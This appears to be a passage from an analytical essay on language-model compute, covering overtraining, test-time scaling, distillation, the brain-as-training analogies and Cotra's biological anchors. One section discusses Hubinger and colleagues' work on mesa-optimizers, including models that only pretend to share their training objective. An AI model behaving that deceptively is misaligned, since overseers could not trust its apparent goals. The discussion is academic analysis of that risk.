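The smaller model takes more compute to train but about 17% less in total, counting both training and use. Training it takes an extra 0.75 × 10²² operations, and running it saves 12 billion operations per token, so the savings offset the extra training after about 630 billion tokens. A developer who expects to process fewer tokens than that should train the larger model.

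Training a smaller model on more text saves more compute when people use the model more. Sardana and colleagues calculate that, for ten trillion tokens of use, a model of 13.6 billion weights trained on 2.84 times as much text would match the quality of a 30-billion-weight model with 28% less compute. The percentage saved can be larger in money than in operations, because chips are inefficient at generating text. For a 70-billion-weight model with two trillion tokens of use, training at the traditional size needs only 1.3% more operations than the size that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest size. Developers can offset some of the extra cost by storing the finished model's weights with fewer digits, which makes each operation cheaper.

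The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply 20 training tokens per weight. With them, the saving in the 13-billion-weight example would be about 28% instead of 17%, because training becomes a smaller part of the total. But Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models of their own, with 10 to 10,000 training tokens per weight, and their results would reduce the saving. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per weight, but more slowly at extreme ratios than formulas fitted to ordinary ratios predict. Their calculation also assumes that the developer can forecast demand and that demand depends only on quality, though they point out that a smaller model answers faster, which may attract more use.

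Developers have moved the same way. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. Google trained its 7-billion-weight Gemma on six trillion tokens, about 860 per weight, and its 9-billion-weight successor on eight trillion, about 890 per weight.

Later work also counts the compute that a model uses to try a problem several times. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observed that studies of total compute had mostly minimised the pretraining loss, without considering task performance or extra compute during use. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included both in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on one attempt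 does worse than a model a tenth of its size that succeeds 10% of the time, because the small model can make ten attempts with the compute the large model uses for one, which gives it a 65% chance of solving the problem.

Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 small models, with between 5 million and 901 million weights, and compared the best models for a fixed training budget and a fixed budget for use. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million weights solved 49.9% of the problems, while the best model trained at the traditional ratio of tokens to weights, which had 455 million weights, solved 27.3%. By the usual count, the small model's budget covered about 3,100 training tokens per weight and 27 attempts at each problem, compared with about 21 tokens per weight and two attempts for the large one. The overtrained models scored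 higher on all eight tasks, though on some of them both kinds of model did very badly (0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions).

The overtrained models also did better after fine-tuning, on all three tasks tested that way. The best number of training tokens per weight was then somewhat lower, which fits earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but it was still far above the traditional ratio. Roberts and colleagues have not yet tested the recipe on models with a billion weights or more. The measure also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among the attempts, which is easy when a program can check the answer but harder for an essay or a diagnosis.

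Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, is another way to move compute from use to training. Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion weights and expects ten trillion tokens of use, which would take 20 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer could pretrain a model with 30 billion weights on ten trillion tokens (1.8 × 10²⁴ operations), have the large model write 100 billion tokens of examples (0.2 × 10²⁴), train the small model on them (0.02 × 10²⁴) and use it for all ten trillion tokens (0.6 × 10²⁴). The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 13% of the compute needed to use the large model, provided that the small one is good enough. The small model's training objective measures only how well it imitates the examples, so all of the saving comes from the developer's choice of its size.

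Sometimes the hardware that runs a model limits its size. The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency to which Byrnes replied notes that Tesla's Hardware 4 car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. That is room for roughly 32 billion weights at four bits each, if the computer stores nothing else. The developer can train on as many miles of driving as it likes in a data centre, but the finished network has to fit in the car's memory. The essay describes the brain's situation as the opposite, because its size is easier to increase than its experience.

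Patel also argues that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so "we can be ludicrously inefficient in training them" and still make money. By the formula above, use takes more operations than training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it trained on. For Olmo 3, that would be 16.5 trillion tokens. After a billion sessions of 5,000 tokens each, training would still account for 77% of all the operations, and after ten billion sessions for 25%. As the number of sessions grows, waste in training matters less for each user, but each token in use still takes 64 billion operations, so there is more reason to reduce that number.

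Patel's argument is about whether training pays for itself. The developer still cares about the cost, because chips wasted on one training run are not available for experiments or the next model. This pressure affects the people who choose the recipe, but gradient descent then trains whatever network they chose, with no penalty for the time it takes.

### Whether a charge for time discourages learned search

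In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that penalizing running time would make mesa-optimizers, trained models that search for ways to reach a goal, less likely to arise. They reasoned that training can either do the computation in advance and store the results as heuristics, or produce a model that searches each time it runs. Search can adapt to situations that training never covered, but it takes computation at every use, so a time penalty favours stored heuristics. A penalty on program length favours search, since a short program that can solve any maze may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze.

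They illustrate the pull towards search with a toy model. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a model that contributes x bits of search of its own in each situation, and it has to share the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

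Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build, so that f(x) = 10x. With 5 kinds of situation, the total is 200 − x, so it is best to have no search. With 20 kinds, the total is 50 + 0.5x, so it is best to have as much search as training can build, which is 100 bits. If we add a penalty of 0.6 for running each bit of search, the total with 20 kinds becomes 50 − 0.1x, and it is again best to have no search. Hubinger and colleagues say their model rests on many questionable assumptions, but it shows why the effect depends on the size of the penalty relative to the variety of situations.

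For a language model, it also depends on whether the charge exists at all.

| Stage | Compute that the weights can change | Charge in the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a standard network | Almost none | None, only a ceiling on each pass |
| Training a network with learned halting | Number of passes per token | Yes, if the developer prices the steps |
| Reinforcement learning on right answers alone | Length of the chain | None below the maximum length |
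| Reinforcement learning with a token price | Length of the chain | Yes, for each token |

Pretraining a standard network therefore doesn't impose the time penalty that the argument needs. A search that fits within the layers uses no extra compute, and one that doesn't fit can't happen in a single pass. Chains of thought relax that limit. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a model able to save and recall intermediate results would be more likely to develop search, because it would no longer have to finish searching before its first output. They had recurrent networks in mind, but a chain of thought also stores intermediate results, and a model can use it to try an approach, reject it and try another. Reinforcement learning doesn't penalize such search, up to the maximum length, unless it includes a penalty per token. That penalty wouldn't discourage a search inside a single pass, and might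 encourage one.

Developers can also write a program to do the search, such as one that collects 27 attempts from a small model and picks the one that passes a check. The model then doesn't have to learn that search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that building search into a system this way might reduce the benefit of learning it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it could make the goals of any mesa-optimizers that do arise less reliable. Working out from first principles which actions serve the training objective takes more computation than pursuing a simpler stand-in for it. The paper gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Ordinary children simply dislike pain, which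 takes less computation but can lead them away from what evolution selected for. Penalizing a model for each token it uses could favour similar shortcuts in its reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed what they called a speculative conjecture, that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a heavy penalty on running time would not rule out models that only pretend to share the training objective, because such models could arise through meta-learning, in which training produces a model that itself learns. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the arguments about favouring fast programs, notes that it isn't clear how directly results about circuits and idealised computers apply to neural networks. Pretraining illustrates this difficulty, because the developer fixes the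 circuit's size beforehand and training does not involve a search for a smaller one.

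## Which biological costs carry over to training and which to inference

A developer pays for compute to search for a training recipe, train the chosen model and run it for users. For animals, evolving an ability takes many lives, learning takes energy and involves danger, and running a brain takes food. How these stages correspond depends on whether training is more like evolution, a lifetime or a mixture of both.

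### Where each cost goes

| Biological cost | Evolution reading | Lifetime reading | Mixed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (generations, lives, deaths) | Training compute | Compute for researchers' experiments | Experiments, plus the part of pretraining that makes the model able to learn |
| Learning (energy, time, mistakes) | Inference compute | Training compute | The rest of pretraining, later training and some inference compute |
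| Running (food for the existing brain) | Inference compute | Inference compute | Inference compute |

The cost of running a brain carries over to inference on every reading, because each compares a released model in use with an animal using the brain it has. The costs of search and learning carry over differently depending on the reading. On the evolution reading, a model learns only when it reads its context, so learning uses inference compute, and training is the long search that came before. On the lifetime reading, the model learns while it trains, and the search consists of the small test models and failed recipes that came earlier.

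On the mixed reading, the cost of pretraining has to be divided between the search and learning rows. Karpathy thinks pretraining both builds circuits for learning from context and stores knowledge, which suggests counting the circuits as search and the knowledge as learning. But each gradient step may do some of both, so a developer can't work out the split from the total training cost.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, practice on artificial patterns cut the text a network then needed by about a third. If that practice did what evolution does for a brain, roughly a third of pretraining would count as search, and more if other kinds of preparation work better. Some of the learning row also corresponds to inference compute, since Amodei places in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

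### Who has a reason to save

A match between a biological cost and an AI cost doesn't show that anything reduces the AI cost. Reducing it takes a cost pressure, which could act on the network's weights (and so on the work it does in one pass), the length of its outputs, or its architecture and size. The nine cells contain only three kinds of compute.

| Kind of compute | Biological cost it matches | Pressure on the weights | Pressure on output length | Pressure on architecture and size |
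|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Search (lifetime reading) | None | None | Little, though researchers save by testing small models |
| Training | Search (evolution reading), learning (lifetime reading) | None | Only if reinforcement learning puts a price on tokens | Strong |
| Inference | Running (every reading), learning (evolution reading) | None, unless the network can stop early and training charges for each step | Only if reinforcement learning puts a price on tokens | Strong |

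On the mixed reading, each part of a cost comes under the pressures on the compute it matches.

Natural selection doesn't favour a search that uses fewer resources, but developers have a reason to make their search cheaper because they pay for it. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the search is the training run. Epoch AI reports that comments from Anthropic suggest Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If pretraining corresponds to lifetime learning, the search is the developers' experiments, which they also make smaller. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* quotes OpenAI's report that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

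How much search evolution did is poor evidence of how much is necessary, because nothing was keeping the amount down. The resources animals use to learn and to run their brains are better evidence of what is achievable, since animals that wasted less of them tended to leave more offspring.

### Pressure on weights and pressure on designs

For the most part, if pretraining is compared to evolution, it has the matching cost but not the pressure. Developers are under that pressure but can act only on designs. On some readings, though, the same limit applies in biology.

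If pretraining is compared to evolution, weights correspond to genes. A genome that builds a wasteful brain tends to leave fewer copies of itself, but pretraining does not penalize weights that make a network compute wastefully.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each token comes closest to selection for an energy-efficient brain, but it reduces the number of tokens without reducing the arithmetic needed for each one. This is like selecting animals for making decisions in fewer seconds, regardless of how much energy their brains use per second. The developer also has to add the penalty deliberately, whereas an animal that wastes food automatically has less of it.

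Selection for a brain that uses less energy acts on the brain's design, much as developers act on a network's. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so selection has to work through things like the number of neurons, the rules for wiring them and how readily they fire. The lifetime reading compares the genome with the code that builds and trains a network, and a developer who shrinks the network changes that code. On this reading, selection and the developer act on corresponding things. Sparse coding in brains, a design feature produced by selection, closely resembles the engineered design of a mixture-of-experts network, since only a small part of the neurons or weights works at any moment.

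On any reading, a physical difference remains. A silent neuron saves energy, so what a brain has learned can change how much energy it uses. In principle, selection could favour learning rules that keep neurons quiet, which would save energy during the animal's life. A standard language model does the same amount of computation on every pass, so no learning rule could produce that saving without different hardware or software.

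### Fly memories and the adult brain

Starved flies die sooner if they have just formed long-term memories. This is a cost of learning, so whether it carries over to training or inference depends on which of the three readings is used.

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the biological cost of forming a lasting memory should correspond to inference compute. But a released model has no good counterpart to lasting memory and can only keep a lesson in its context. The main cost is then keeping the lesson rather than writing it. By Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3, a 4,000-token lesson takes up about 1.3 gigabytes of memory for as long as the model holds it, which is more like a running cost. Pretraining doesn't penalize this memory use, so it wouldn't teach a model to be selective about what it keeps.

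If pretraining is compared to lifetime learning, the flies' early death corresponds to training compute. Training on a token takes three times the arithmetic of a forward pass alone, so a lasting change to the weights also takes extra resources. But a gradient step takes the same compute however much the model learns from it, whereas the flies died early only when they formed long-term memories. Starving flies stop forming long-term memories about danger, but gradient descent has no mechanism for skipping a batch of text, so a developer can save compute only by choosing what to train on.

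Under the mixed reading, the short-lived kind of fly memory, which takes little energy, resembles information in the context, and the kind that takes more energy resembles information in the weights. The comparison is imperfect because the low-energy memory in Li and van Rossum's model is also a change in the synapses, while information in the context changes no weights.

An adult human brain uses 20% of the body's resting energy for running and learning combined. All of this energy counts as inference on the evolution reading, but the lifetime reading requires dividing it between training and inference, and nobody has measured the split.

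If pretraining is compared to evolution, the brain's efficiency suggests that gradient descent should find algorithms that use little computation in each forward pass, but pretraining lacks the pressure to produce them. If pretraining is compared to lifetime learning, the brain's efficiency suggests that developers should design networks that need little compute to run, and they have done so by training small models on extra text. The brain's efficiency is therefore better evidence about the designs developers choose than about what happens inside a trained network.

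### Cotra's two estimates

Biological estimates of how much compute training needs differ enormously depending on which reading one chooses. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written while she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI here means AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on six "biological anchors", two of which correspond directly to the lifetime and evolution readings.

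Ajeya Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. She assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which gives 10²⁴ operations. This total counts everything the brain does in those years, including seeing and moving. That makes it fair to compare with training compute, which also includes the passes in which a network only makes predictions.

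Cotra then raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, a step she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that existing models needed more than a lifetime of data. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another reason was that babies may inherit expectations about faces, objects or language that a network has to learn.

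Cotra likened the brain's computing rate to the energy a machine uses in operation, and the brain's total computation over a lifetime to the energy needed to manufacture the machine. In a brief comparison of human technologies with natural ones, the researcher Paul Christiano had found that human technologies tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in operation but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacture. If this holds for AI, it would be easier to match the brain in inference compute than in training compute.

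She also thought a training run that companies could already afford was unlikely to be enough, since they had every reason to try one. Removing most of those cases raised the median to 10²⁸.

The evolution anchor is the computing done by all animals' brains since the first neurons. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that its nervous system does about 10,000 operations a second. With 10²¹ of these animals alive at any time, they do 10²⁵ operations a second in total. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. This is 10¹⁷ times the computing of one human lifetime.

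This total leaves out bodies and surroundings, which rerunning evolution would also require simulating. But there are also reasons to think the total is far too high. Cotra points out that the size of animal populations depended on how many animals their habitats could feed, not on how many an efficient search would need, and that number of offspring is a very noisy measure of ability. AlphaStar's training run took about 10²³ operations, which by her figures equals the computation in a hundredth of a second of evolution. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

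The other four anchors fall between these two. For these, Cotra used the brain's computing rate to estimate how much compute the model would use when it runs, then worked out how much training such a model would need.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median estimate (operations) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short trials | The brain's computing rate | 10³¹ | 20% |
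| Genome | The brain's computing rate and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium trials | The brain's computing rate | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long trials | The brain's computing rate | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing by all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution estimate is too low.

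In the neural network anchors, a trial is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped. Training compute is the operations per second of experience, times the seconds in a trial, times the number of trials. For the long-trial anchor, Cotra's typical values are about 10¹⁶ operations a second, a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds) per trial and 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, so her median of 10³⁸ operations corresponds to about one year-long trial per weight. This is close to a mixed reading, with feedback as slow as in evolution but a search that uses gradient descent. The feedback is slow because the model may need abilities, such as learning new skills quickly, that selection could act on only over a lifetime. Using gradient descent makes the estimate a thousand times lower than evolution's.

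The genome anchor replaces those weights with 750 million, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact network soon, and tested the idea by considering mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. She calculated that if training only had to search among networks of that size, a program that learned new video games as well as people do might have cost about $2.25 million to train in 2020, but nobody had built one despite various attempts.

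### Where training runs stand now

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in mid-2026, a year after the model came out. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies publish little about their runs, so there may be larger ones. Many of the figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, but labels the Claude figure speculative. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern.

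Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much computation as Cotra's unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime, and a twentieth of her median lifetime estimate. The evolution estimate is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger than the run. If training compute grew fivefold every year, closing that gap would take about two decades.

But her estimates assumed the algorithms of 2020, which have since improved. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander found that she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that their efficiency triples each year. Tripling each year for the five years to mid-2025 gives a 243-fold gain, so Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms. That is 12 times the lifetime median and about one-eightieth of the lowest neural network anchor. At 30% a year, the run would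 be equivalent to only 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, still below the lifetime median.

Cotra associated transformative AI with world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. Nothing like that has happened, so if the threefold figure is right, the lifetime estimate looks too low for present-day networks. But Cotra worried that algorithms might improve faster on tasks that researchers can measure and optimise directly than on the tasks a transformative model must do, so the threefold figure may not carry over.

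Cotra's overall forecast put the median date in the early 2050s, which Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten now considers implausibly late. He mainly blames the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of the model, expected effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

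Alexander argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancel out and the middle one alone gives nearly the same date. (He gives the evolution estimate as 10⁴⁵ operations, but Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹.) This is a good defence of the average, but it doesn't help someone who accepts only one anchor, since the lifetime and evolution medians differ by a factor of 10¹³. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, closing that gap would take about 13 years, and at 3.6 a year about 23. Both figures assume that growth continues that long. Cotra assumed that spending on a single run would level off at 1% of the largest economy's output, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report.

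### Byrnes and Pope on the two estimates

Byrnes and Pope both reject evolution as the model for AI training, which leaves little reason to use the larger estimate, 10⁴¹ operations. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that engineers take the place of evolution. If so, nobody will repeat the computation that this estimate counts.

Byrnes has also defended the lifetime estimate, assuming that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm very different from today's networks, that people can understand it, and that someone will find it. He doesn't fully accept these assumptions, but if they are true, he sees no reason for Cotra's thousandfold increase. Today's networks would need enormous amounts of data because they use the wrong algorithm, and companies wouldn't have built the right one yet because nobody knows how it works. He also thinks a computer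 might need fewer operations than the estimate for a brain, once engineers have improved the program. For example, thirty neurons wired in a ring might only produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer can get from one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

If he is right, the lifetime estimate covers the computation used in learning but not in finding the learning algorithm. If training is compared to lifetime learning, that search corresponds to researchers' experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. In Cotra's figures for biology, evolution's search took 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one lifetime's learning. Dividing it among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived still leaves a million lifetimes of computation per person.

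*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* explains that the ratios should differ because what an organism learns is lost when it dies, a waste that AI developers avoid. Pope's argument is about the speed of progress, but it also implies that the evolution estimate is a poor guide to what training requires.

However, a developer can't replace the search with a bigger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked improvements that rival companies had found through experiments. If so, the search row matters as much as the learning row on the lifetime reading, but Cotra's lifetime anchor covers only learning.

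### An analogy with several settings

A sceptic could object that an analogy this adjustable proves nothing. Someone who wants models to use little energy can choose the evolution reading and cite the brain's energy use. Someone who expects training to become cheap can choose the lifetime reading and cite how children learn. If neither reading works, the mixed reading can assign any biological resource use to both training and inference.

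The objection is fair against people who switch readings between arguments. For example, someone might argue that selection made brains efficient, so gradient descent will make models efficient, and then that a child learns to speak from a modest number of words, so training should soon need much less text. The first argument treats training as evolution and the second treats it as childhood. If training corresponds to evolution, childhood corresponds to learning in context, so the child's few words are evidence about in-context learning. Anyone who keeps to one reading must give up one of the two arguments or find another reason for it.

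The mixed reading is harder to constrain, since its split between search and learning can be adjusted to fit the conclusion. Only measurements can determine the split. If researchers found a preparation that gave a network the ability to learn and cut the text it then needed by 90%, most of pretraining would count as search. Lee and colleagues found a cut of about a third, which is too small to justify counting that much of pretraining as search.

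We can tell whether there is pressure to reduce a cost by checking whether it appears in an objective, without relying on the analogy. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues further that evolution then has no role left in forecasts about AI. Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Once other carmakers know the reason, they can learn nothing about their own cars from those explosions. In the same way, anyone who knows why evolution produced a result, and knows that AI development lacks the cause, should stop citing that result.

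Brains evolved to be thrifty because animals that wasted food had fewer offspring. Pretraining has no similar pressure, so the brain's thrift is weak evidence that trained networks will be thrifty. This objection is weaker against estimates such as Cotra's lifetime figure, which is based on the computation a brain does while growing up. A brain learns a language and a trade on about 20 watts, so such a design is possible, whatever the reason for its thrift. That doesn't show that gradient descent or a team of engineers will find one, or how much compute the search would take.

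The claim that a cost has no effect without a pressure to reduce it can also be tested. It would be wrong if networks that could stop early learned to use less computation without a penalty for computing, but Graves found the opposite.
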